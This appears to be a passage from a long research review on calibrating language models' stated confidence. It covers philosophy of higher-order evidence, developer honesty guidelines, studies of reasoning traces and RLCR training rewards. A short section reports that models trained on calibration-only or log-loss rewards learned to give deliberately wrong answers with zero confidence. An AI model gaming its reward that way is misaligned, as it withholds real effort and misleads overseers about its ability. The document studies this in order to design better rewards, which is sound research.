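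Proofs are perhaps the critics' strongest example. Suppose someone proves a theorem correctly and then learns that they may have taken a drug that disrupts logical thinking. The premises still guarantee the conclusion, and in standard probability theory a logical truth always has probability 1. Lowering confidence in the theorem means giving conclusive evidence less weight than it deserves. Christensen accepts this consequence and holds that higher-order evidence can leave a person with no response that satisfies every standard of rationality.

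Maria Lasonen-Aarnio makes a more general objection in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014). One could add an exception to a good rule for weighing evidence, so that people lower their confidence in its conclusion whenever they have evidence that they misapplied the rule. But they could also have evidence that they misapplied the rule with its exception. Either the exceptions never end, or some final rule still applies even when people have evidence that they are misapplying it. If that is acceptable for the final rule, it is unclear why it was not acceptable for the original one.

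She also argues that ignoring the nurse seems so bad because ignoring such warnings is a dangerous habit. In most cases like this one, the diagnosis would be less sound than it seemed. People can reasonably criticise the habit even when the diagnosis, and the doctor's confidence in it, happened to fit the evidence.

The regress is less of a problem for someone who only needs a number. If a model assigns equal probability to its reasoning having a 91 or a 99 percent chance of being sound, the formula gives the same result as it would for 95 percent. With c and b held fixed, only the average of r matters, so adding layers of doubt is not in itself a reason to keep lowering the reported percentage. This doesn't refute Lasonen-Aarnio, because averaging is itself a rule that someone could misapply.

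### A rule to carry out and a rule to attempt

Miriam Schoenfield's *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018) explains much of the disagreement. She distinguishes the plan that would be most accurate if a person followed it perfectly from the plan that is best to make, given that the person may fail to follow it.

Suppose there are 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the evidence always identifies the right one to anyone who reads it correctly. One plan is to be certain of whichever answer the evidence supports, and the other is to be 80 percent confident in it. The last column of the table shows the result for someone who attempts each plan but misreads the evidence in 20 of the cases.

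| Plan | Brier score if carried out perfectly | Brier score with 20 misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| Be certain of what the evidence supports | 0 | 0.20 |
| Be 80 percent confident in it | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Certainty is the best plan for a perfect reader, and 80 percent is better for the fallible one.

The column with the misreadings is the relevant one for a model's stated confidence. A developer cannot make a model's reasoning sound by telling it to reason soundly, and users need a number that predicts how often the actual system is right. Lasonen-Aarnio and other critics may well be right about what an ideal thinker should believe, but that would not change what a fallible system should report.

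They are still right that a blanket discount makes the report less accurate in the 80 cases where the reading was correct, although it limits the damage in the other 20. A check that could tell some of the misreadings from the correct readings would do better than any uniform discount.

### One number or two

Even if doubt about the reasoning should count, a model could either include it in a single percentage or report it separately. A user who has to act immediately needs the single percentage, because their decision depends only on whether it is above their threshold, not on whether the risk of error comes from unsound reasoning or weak evidence.

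A second quantity becomes useful when the user can check the answer first. Consider two answers, each with an 80 percent chance of being correct:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the reasoning is sound (r) | 75% | 99% |
| Chance of being correct if it is sound (c) | 95% | 80.2% |
| Chance of being correct if it is not (b) | 35% | 60% |
| P(correct) | 80% | 80% |

Suppose an expert can tell for certain whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound. Checking answer A moves its probability from 80 percent to either 95 or 35 percent. A user with a threshold of 90 percent would accept none of these answers before the check and three-quarters of them after it. Checking answer B almost always leaves it at about 80 percent, so the user still rejects it. The expected Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.0925 for answer A and hardly changes for answer B. A user who sees only "80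 percent" on both answers cannot tell which to send to the expert.

John Maynard Keynes described a similar gap long before language models. He distinguished the balance of evidence, which is how strongly it favours a conclusion, from its weight, which is how much evidence there is. In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), James Joyce argues that the balance shows up in the probability itself, while the weight shows up mainly in how concentrated and stable a person's opinions about the underlying chances are.

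Suppose one model has been right on 8 of 10 checked answers of a certain type, and another on 800 of 1,000. A simple estimate of accuracy is 80 percent for both. The balance of evidence is the same, but the evidence for the second model has much more weight. One more wrong answer would lower the first model's estimate to 73 percent (8 of 11) and the second's only to 79.9 percent.

A probability's resilience is how little it is expected to move, which can differ from its weight. One person may know that a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, but not which, while another knows that a coin is fair. Both should give heads a probability of 50 percent. A single glance at the coin will move the first person's probability to 0 or 100 percent, whereas the second person could study the coin for hours and stay at 50. More evidence of the right kind usually makes a probability more resilient, but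 how much the probability moves also depends on what is left to find out.

Lewis, who argued against rounding forecasts, proposes stating a precise number along with its resilience, meaning how much it would be likely to change with more work. A forecaster might give a 12 percent chance of famine and add that another five hours of work would probably move the estimate by about 6 points. Or they could give a range for what a group of excellent forecasters would say. A model could write 80 percent for answer A and add that it expects a check to change this by 22.5 points on average. Developers could test such statements by running the check and measuring the change.

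In such statements, the expected rises and falls have to cancel out. For answer A, a 75 percent chance of rising by 15 points balances a 25 percent chance of falling by 45. If, by the model's own estimates, a check would lower its number on average, the model should lower the number now. Low resilience is therefore no reason to discount the reported number further, and a reader told "80 percent, but I'm not very sure of that" has no reason to act as if the probability were 70.

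### Institutions that keep the two apart

US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already use two-part reports, in the two-scale systems described in the first section. Under the US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts' confidence can depend on the logic behind the judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the topic. This confidence therefore covers something close to reasoning confidence as well as the weight of the evidence.

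The IPCC rates evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high, and derives a confidence level from the two ratings. It normally adds a probability only at the top two confidence levels, so readers rarely have to interpret a precise-looking probability that rests on weak evidence. But they also get no probability for many of the questions on which experts disagree, although readers may still have to make decisions about them.

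When an assessment reports probability and confidence separately, readers still need to know how to combine them. Suppose it gives an event a 90 percent chance with "low confidence". Readers can't tell from that label whether the analysts have already allowed for the chance that their analysis is flawed. If they have, the reader should use 90 percent. If the 90 applies only when the analysis is sound, the reader has to adjust it. For example, if the analysis has a 70 percent chance of being sound, and the event would have a 50 percent chance otherwise, the reader should use 78 percent.

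For language models, the clearest arrangement is probably to report a percentage that already includes every known source of doubt, followed by reasoning confidence or resilience to help readers decide whether to check the answer. The label would have to make clear that readers should not discount the percentage again. Some of the training experiments below address whether models can report reasoning confidence accurately.

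There is a case for leaving some doubts out of a number that is reported publicly. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights" from their credence "all things considered", which takes account of what their peers think. Someone might have a credence of 80 percent by their own lights and 60 percent all things considered. The essay suggests that the "by my lights" number is usually more useful to report publicly, because other people can then combine the opinions themselves.

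Suppose one model independently estimates 80 percent, another estimates 40 percent, and a user averages the two to get 60. If the first model is shown the second's answer and moves to 60 before reporting, while the second still reports 40, the user's average falls to 50 because the second model's estimate has been counted twice. Software that combines several models should therefore collect their estimates before they are shown each other's answers. Double counting is a reason to leave others' opinions out of a reported number, but not a model's doubts about its own reasoning. If a model detects that it skipped a step, the user lacks that information, and leaving it out of the model's estimate would make the combined estimate worse.

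### Counting the same doubt twice

The soundness formula can also count a doubt twice, especially after someone has relabelled a model's confidence levels. In the example with 400 checked answers, the model wrote 95 on 180 of them and got 153 right, a hit rate of 85 percent. Some of the 27 errors came from unsound reasoning, so the 85 percent already includes the average unreliability of the process that produced those answers.

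A user who then remembers that the model's reasoning is unsound 10 percent of the time might apply the formula to the 85 percent. With b at 50 percent, the result is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 81.5 percent. This is 3.5 points too low, because the 85 percent already reflects the errors caused by unsound reasoning. Language models also make things up and tend to be overconfident, but this is no reason to lower a measured hit rate either, because it was just as true of the answers that the user checked.

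The number should change only in response to information that distinguishes this answer from the others in its band, such as a failed tool call or a contradiction between two steps. Suppose 36 of the 180 answers contain such a contradiction, and 22 of these are correct. Of the other 144 answers, 131 are correct.

| Answers marked 95 | Number | Correct | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a contradiction | 36 | 22 | 61% |
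| Without one | 144 | 131 | 91% |
| All | 180 | 153 | 85% |

A contradiction should lower the number from 85 to 61, and the absence of one should raise it to 91. If the user lowered only the flagged answers and left the rest at 85, the average confidence would be about 80 percent, and the user would be underconfident overall. Making both adjustments lowers the Brier score from 0.128 to 0.113, an improvement that relabelling the whole band could not achieve.

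In log-odds, the adjustment has the same form as the one that relates a band's hit rate to overall accuracy:

new log-odds = log-odds of the band's hit rate + ln(share of correct answers with the sign / share of wrong answers with the sign)

Here 14 percent of the correct answers and 52 percent of the wrong ones contain a contradiction, so finding one lowers the log-odds that an answer is correct by 1.28, from 1.73 to 0.45.

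Both shares have to come from answers within the band. The model may have detected some contradictions and written 80 instead of 95 because of them. Contradictions would then be a stronger sign of error among all 400 answers than among those marked 95. A user who applied the shares from all 400 to the 95 band would penalise an answer partly for something the model had already taken into account.

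The same problem arises before anyone has measured hit rates. The formula needs c, the model's confidence if its reasoning is sound, but a stated 95 could be c or could already include some doubt about the reasoning. A developer could ask the model for c and its doubt about the reasoning separately, but would still have to check the combined result against correct answers.

Measured hit rates are therefore the better starting point wherever they exist for similar questions. The formula is most useful where no such rates exist, such as on a new kind of task or for extreme claims. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model is right at least 99.9 percent of the time would take about 3,000 checked answers with no errors. Few users will have that many, so an estimate of how often such reasoning goes wrong may be their only reason to distrust a stated confidence of 99.9 percent.

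### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In the October 2025 version of its document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to be forthright with users about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", and to clarify uncertainty whenever needed. A developer or user could override this default only with an explicit instruction.

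In the same version, OpenAI listed "suggesting how the response could improve with more information" as one option for requests where the assistant lacks information about what the user wants. Such a remark is a rough statement of resilience, because it tells the user that the answer might change and what could change it.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The current version, from 29 October 2026, has five main values, one of which is honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be transparent about what they do and don't know, and that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the document.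 In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers its general-access Claude models. In it, Anthropic says it wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty. An independent guide with the same title summarises those standards as being truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative and free of epistemic cowardice.

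Calibration is the more specific requirement when a model states a percentage. If a model reported 99.9 percent confidence in the answers in the first example, with r at 95 and b at 50, it would be right only 97.4 percent of the time. It would be miscalibrated even if 99.9 percent were the right confidence assuming each argument was sound. A calibrated percentage therefore has to account for the chance that the reasoning is unsound, and count it only once.

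A model can be forthright about its confidence with either one number or two, but being forthright is also a reason to mention a specific doubt that the user could resolve. For example, the model could write "97 percent" and add that most of the remaining risk comes from a unit conversion it has not checked. The percentage would already account for that risk, and the user would know which step to check.

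## Tests of reasoning models: does reasoning make confidence more accurate

A model can allow for errors in its reasoning only if it has some way to detect them. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. The trace may contain false starts, rival answers and failed checks, which the model can draw on when it states its confidence. Studies of existing models have reached different conclusions about whether the trace makes the stated confidence more accurate, partly because they compared different things.

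### Reasoning compared with no reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same four base models, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. In a single reply, each model answered a question, assessed its answer and chose one of ten confidence ranges. The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Answering and rating in one reply reversed the relation between confidence and accuracy in the activations of one small base model. These models also did both in one reply, but their stated confidence still tended to be higher for correct answers.

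On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57 percent right and its ordinary counterpart 64 percent. GLM-Z1's confidence was still more accurate, with a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643), so higher accuracy does not explain the result.

Reasoning also spread the answers over more bands. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put over 80 percent of its trivia answers in the 85 or 95 percent range, while a reasoning model built on the same base used more of the bands, though it rarely went below 55. In the three exceptions, all on multiple-choice tests, the ordinary model had the better AUROC. It tended to write 95 when the answer it had worked out was among the options, and 85 when it wasn't and the model chose the closest one. Failing to find its own answer on the list gives a model good reason to doubt that answer, and it should use that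 information, although Yoon and colleagues call the resulting advantage unearned.

Qwen3-32B should give the cleanest comparison because it can run with reasoning on or off. Its reported ECE on trivia fell from 0.207 to 0.063 with reasoning on. However, the paper lists figures identical to three decimals on every test for Qwen3 with reasoning and another model, QwQ, so one set is probably a copying error. The other model pairs still support the conclusion that reasoning makes confidence more accurate.

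To find out which parts of the trace matter, the researchers edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had it answer again. These are the results on trivia:

| Trace given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
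| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing the whole reasoning trace lowered accuracy by only three points but more than tripled the expected calibration error (ECE), so on these questions reasoning improved calibration more than accuracy. Most of the calibration benefit came from considering alternatives and backtracking, and little came from the passage in which the model assessed its confidence.

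After GPT-4.1 rewrote the reasoning traces to remove hedges, the model reported almost only two confidence bands, 95 and 65, yet these separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original spread did. Part of that gain could come from the editing, because GPT-4.1's own knowledge of the answers may have influenced which doubts it left in.

Ordinary models improved too when their prompt included three example traces. GLM-4's ECE on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029. But adding "Wait" to the end of a trace to make reasoning models continue did not reliably help.

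### More reasoning compared with less

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reasoned. Averaged over five datasets, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts that a model either knows or doesn't, accuracy rose slightly but ECE rose much more.

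The researchers then looked only at questions that the models got wrong at every setting. ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from the lowest setting to the highest. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence, so both models were more confident in their wrong answers at the highest setting.

That alone does not make a model worse calibrated. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and always states 80 percent confidence, then, with more reasoning, gets 87 right and always states 87 percent. It is perfectly calibrated both times, although its confidence in the 13 remaining errors has risen by 7 points. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of harm because confidence rose faster than accuracy there.

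Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reach a stronger conclusion from a different task in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took sentences from IPCC climate reports, hid the experts' confidence labels, and asked models to guess each label from four options. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7 percent correctly without reasoning. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0 percent with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7 percent at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7 percent at the maximum budget. The labels it chose were on average 6 percent too confident without reasoning and 21.3 percent too confident with 384 tokens.

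The test had only 300 sentences, so the early gain of 3.3 points could be due to chance. More importantly, the task measures how well a model judges the experts' confidence in a claim, not how confident the model is in its own answer. A model could overrate the evidence for climate claims and still give accurate probabilities that its answers are right.

Search helped far more than reasoning did. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 48.7 percent of the sentences correctly without search and 89.3 percent with it. Lacombe and colleagues plausibly conclude that access to evidence is the main bottleneck. However, the reports are public and print the label right after each sentence, so searches may often have returned the label itself.

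These results are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues. Some reasoning can bring up alternatives the model would otherwise overlook, but further reasoning on a question it cannot answer may only add support for the answer it already has.

### Confidence before and after solving

In *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings*, Kale (2026) measured how much a model learns about its chances by attempting a question. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first estimated their chance of solving each question, then attempted it, then saw their own answer and estimated the probability that it was right.

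| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maths | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maths | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

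Solving the problems made little difference to calibration on trivia. On maths, it greatly improved Claude's discrimination, which had been no better than chance. On logic puzzles, Claude's calibration became clearly worse, since the 95 percent intervals for its ECE before and after solving do not overlap. The fall in its AUROC is less certain.

Kale suggests that extended reasoning can produce false certainty. Another possible explanation is the study's limit of 450 tokens per reply. Solving a logic puzzle can easily take more than that, so Claude may have been rating unfinished solutions that looked sound so far but that the grader marked wrong. GPT-5.4 improved under the same limit, so the limit doesn't fully explain the result unless it cut off Claude's answers more often.

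Even after solving the problems, both models had Brier scores above 0.25 on logic, as did GPT-5.4 on maths, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every answer 50 percent confidence.

Kale also examined 200 wrong answers. The models were most confident in those containing invented facts. Attempting the question lowered their average confidence in these answers from 84 percent to 76 percent, which was still far too high.

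### Trace length

A model that is unsure tends to try more approaches, so an answer that follows a long reasoning trace may be more likely to be wrong. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that trace length distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well as stated confidence did. The average AUROCs of the two measures were within 2 to 3 points of each other. They then put both measures on a common scale and added them. In four models with 32 billion parameters, the sum distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than either measure alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. So the trace contains information about correctness that the models' stated confidence leaves out.

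Harder questions need longer solutions, but this does not explain the whole effect, because length still predicted correctness better than chance among maths problems of similar difficulty. The researchers also tested whether the effect came from GRPO, a common training algorithm that divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length and so penalises long wrong answers less. Length remained predictive after they trained a model without that division.

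A single long trace is weaker evidence of a wrong answer than these averages suggest. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for right ones, depending on the benchmark, but that the two distributions overlapped heavily. A few extreme cases can also inflate the difference between means. In one of Devic and colleagues' models, wrong trivia answers averaged 2,846 characters and right ones 795, while the medians were 836 and 631.

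How well length works as a confidence signal also depends on the type of question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports AUROCs for length of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. On one maths test, length worked as well in models without reasoning training as in models with it, which contradicts Devic and colleagues' view that the signal emerges from such training. Althoubi attributes this to open-ended maths producing a wide range of lengths in any model.

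In all eight models that Althoubi tested, trace length was less informative on other tests than on the maths test used for fitting. Two of the four other tests were multiple choice, so the change of format probably explains some of the drop. A cut-off for trace length, like a band's hit rate, should therefore be based on the kind of question it will be used on.

### Agreement between attempts

If a model makes different mistakes each time it tries a problem, its wrong answers differ, so agreement between attempts is a sign that the answer is correct. Agreement is misleading when the model keeps making the same mistake.

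Althoubi measured how often that happens in two sizes of Qwen3, running the same weights with reasoning on and off and sampling eight answers per question. If n of the answers to a question are wrong, and nₐ of those give the particular answer a, the probability that two wrong answers match is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. If four of six wrong answers are "12" and the other two are "15", C is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47.

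Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons across model sizes and datasets. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, C rose from 0.297 to 0.487. C also rose on the problems that the model got wrong repeatedly in both modes, so the increase does not merely reflect the harder errors that remain when reasoning is on.

Agreement across eight attempts at the same question remained the strongest single signal in the study, though it was slightly weaker with reasoning. On tests not used for fitting, its AUROC for the larger model was 0.893 without reasoning and 0.830 with it. A formula combining agreement with five other signals, including trace length, did no better on those tests than agreement alone. Trace length seems to add information to a single stated confidence but little to agreement.

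A model can give the same answer on most attempts and still be wrong. Althoubi cites a study by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 percent of the difficult science questions where more than 80 percent of its attempts agreed.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret after reasoning. The model usually settles on an answer in its reasoning trace before writing it in the final line, so a high probability there may mean only that the model is copying its conclusion. In the smaller Qwen3 model, the answer's token probability had a positive weight in the combined formula with reasoning off and a negative weight with reasoning on. The negative weight does not show that a high token probability would predict errors by itself, because the weight also depends on the other five signals.

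### Doubt, backtracking and checking

Backtracking is an ambiguous sign of accuracy, because it shows both that the model made a mistake and that it noticed one. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 small models. In the text-only models, accuracy was 12.4 points higher when the trace contained a self-correction and 13.9 points lower when it expressed doubt. Among traces with at least one detected error, accuracy was 39 points higher when the trace contained a self-correction.

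Hard questions produce more doubt, so the researchers also compared traces for the same problem, using eight traces for each of 250 maths problems. With reasoning on, traces that contained a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than other traces for the same problem. Expressed doubt made almost no difference, which suggests that it mainly reflects how hard the question is.

Longer traces also tend to contain more hedges. For one model in Althoubi's data, the number of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807, which dropped to 0.474 after he removed the effect of length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) also controlled for length and found denser hedging in wrong traces on one reasoning task but no clear difference on another. Self-correction was not clearly related to correctness on either task. *SELFDOUBT* proposes a ratio that measures whether explicit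 checks offset the expressed doubt, which seems more promising than counting hedges.

In Nyandwi and colleagues' most striking result, text-only models were right 99.6 percent of the time when the judge, GPT-4o, considered a trace's certainty appropriate to its reasoning, and 20.0 percent of the time otherwise. This result is less useful because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling, and a right answer may have led it to consider a confident trace appropriate.

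Where token probabilities are available, changes in a model's uncertainty as it reasons can also help predict whether its answer is correct. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarised the slope and shape of uncertainty over each reasoning trace in five models, and used these summaries to predict correctness on maths and logic questions with an AUROC of up to 0.807.

Mei and colleagues gave each reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the model that wrote it and asked for a new confidence figure. When the prompt told the copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90–95 percent confidence nearly doubled. A copy's objections may be more informative than its approval, because an objection has to identify a specific flaw.

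### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking a model's steps is an imperfect test of its answer, because models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), human reviewers found faulty reasoning behind about 8 percent of an early model's correct answers on competition maths, and behind 30 percent at the hardest level. For later models, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that requiring a correct proof as well as a correct answer reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8 percent and o3's by almost 30 percent.

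Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, deliberately chose 32 problems that a small model had solved only through faulty reasoning. These are the results for stronger models:

| Model | Right answers | With faulty reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
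| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The rates should be lower on ordinary problems. They also depend on what counts as faulty. Mang and colleagues' categories include slips that do not affect the result, whereas *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) let its annotators ignore such slips.

The o4-mini results illustrate why confidence in an answer can properly differ from confidence in the reasoning behind it. A perfectly informed judge would give all 25 answers 100 percent confidence, but would give the reasoning 100 percent in 13 cases and 0 in the other 12, an average of 52 percent. A teacher or mathematician who wants to reuse the argument needs to know the confidence in the reasoning, while someone who only wants the result needs the confidence in the answer.

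Nyandwi and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of how often unsound reasoning still leads to a right answer, which the soundness formula requires. Models were right 96 to 99 percent of the time when no failure was detected in their reasoning. When at least one was detected, reasoning models were right 41 percent of the time on MATH-500 and 17 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. The 41 and 17 percent figures are probably too high for the formula, because some models had corrected the error before answering and because one type of failure, the "lucky guess", by definition occurs only with right answers.

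Automatic checkers make enough mistakes that it is hard to tell which right answers rest on faulty reasoning. According to *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 judged proofs with 90.8 percent accuracy, about as well as people. Suppose it checks 1,000 right answers, of which 100 have faulty reasoning, and is equally accurate on sound and faulty arguments. It would flag about 91 of the faulty ones and 83 of the sound ones, so nearly half its objections would be mistaken. Arguments that reach the right answer may also be unusually hard to grade, as *FindTheFlaws* (2025) found with programming questions.

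### When the trace is not how the model got the answer

A trace can also be a poor record of the computation behind the answer. Mang and colleagues had a small model answer problems without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 percent of the problems, depending on the dataset. In one dataset the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6 percent of the time. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83 percent of the problems where the trace had jumped to it without a valid derivation. The researchers think the model had probably memorised many of these answers in training.

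If a model recalled its answer, an error in the written steps is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Flawless steps are also weaker evidence that it is right, since the model may have written them to fit an answer it already had. Training can encourage this because, as *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* notes, it typically rewards a correct answer whether or not the trace is valid.

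Trace length and agreement between attempts can still predict correctness when the trace is unfaithful, because they rely on a measured association rather than the content of the steps. But a model that has memorised a wrong answer may write a short trace and repeat the answer in every attempt, in which case both signals would wrongly indicate that the answer is correct.

Stated confidence depends on the written trace. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, removing the alternatives from a trace barely changed the accuracy of the answers but made the confidence much less accurate. If a model writes several paragraphs supporting an answer it has already chosen, those paragraphs may raise its confidence without adding any evidence. This could be one reason more reasoning made o3-mini more confident in its wrong answers. Researchers could test this by adding supporting text with no new information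 to traces with right and wrong answers, then measuring how much the stated confidence changes in each case.

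## Training experiments: teaching models to use the whole scale

Reasoning gives a model information about its answer, but ordinary training does little to make the model use that information when it states a confidence figure. Several recent experiments change the training so that the figure affects the model's score.

### Training on correctness alone

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, software scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the standard scheme, a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. An answer with a 20 percent chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so the model does best if it always guesses. Confidence doesn't affect the score, so the model also loses no points for sounding certain.

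Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Afterwards, the model stated 85 to 100 percent confidence on all kinds of questions. On six unfamiliar tests, its accuracy hardly changed, but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues call their alternative RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. After answering, the model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

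z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a proper score. With a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its probability of being correct, p. It also rises with p, so training rewards both better answers and accurate probabilities.

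Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell to zero and calibration was perfect.

Log loss has a similar problem even with the correctness term included. The average reward for an honest report is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, which is higher than the average reward for an honest attempt at a hard question. In a toy task where the model had to predict the next of five random outcomes, training with log loss led it to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. The model trained with the Brier score kept attempting the task and was right 34 percent of the time. On HotpotQA, training with log loss did not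 lead to this behavior, though the model was slightly less accurate than the one trained with the Brier score.

These are the main results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

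Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the uncertainty analysis. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped the analysis. RLCR improved calibration less in Qwen3-8B, where its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for correctness-only training.

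Damani and colleagues also tried giving the model 0.5 points for answering "I don't know". The model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, much worse than with RLCR. Under that reward, the model only has to learn whether its chance of being right is above 50 percent, so the reward doesn't train it to distinguish a 60 percent chance from a 90 percent chance.

### Why bunching survives

Histograms of the RLCR model's confidence on HotpotQA cover the whole range, with many answers between 40 and 80 percent. The training questions probably contributed to this spread. Damani and colleagues had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model's chance of success varied widely. The histograms group confidence into ten ranges, so they don't show whether the answers in a range have many different confidence values or just one.

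Wang and colleagues found much more bunching in stated confidence. They sampled ten responses to each problem in a maths training set from off-the-shelf versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. In every model, fewer than 5 percent of responses stated confidence below 50 percent, and confidence bunched near the top of the scale for both wrong and correct answers. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B used an average of about 16 different confidence values per maths test, and the three most common accounted for 68 percent of its responses.

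Their explanation is that reinforcement learning only learns from numbers the model actually writes. They prove that the average push on a confidence value, meaning the change that training makes to its logit, is proportional to

(probability of writing the value) × (average reward for that value − average reward over all values)

If the model writes a value 1 percent of the time, the training update for that value is at most a hundredth of what its reward alone would justify.

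Suppose an answer has a 50 percent chance of being right and the model writes either 95 or 50 as its confidence. Writing 50 scores 0.45², or 0.2025, higher on average. If the model already writes 50 half the time, training pushes it towards 50 with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2025, or about 0.05. If it writes 50 only 1 percent of the time, the push is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2025, or about 0.002, roughly 25 times weaker. At that rate, with eight responses per question as in these experiments, 50 would not appear in any response to 92 percent of such questions.

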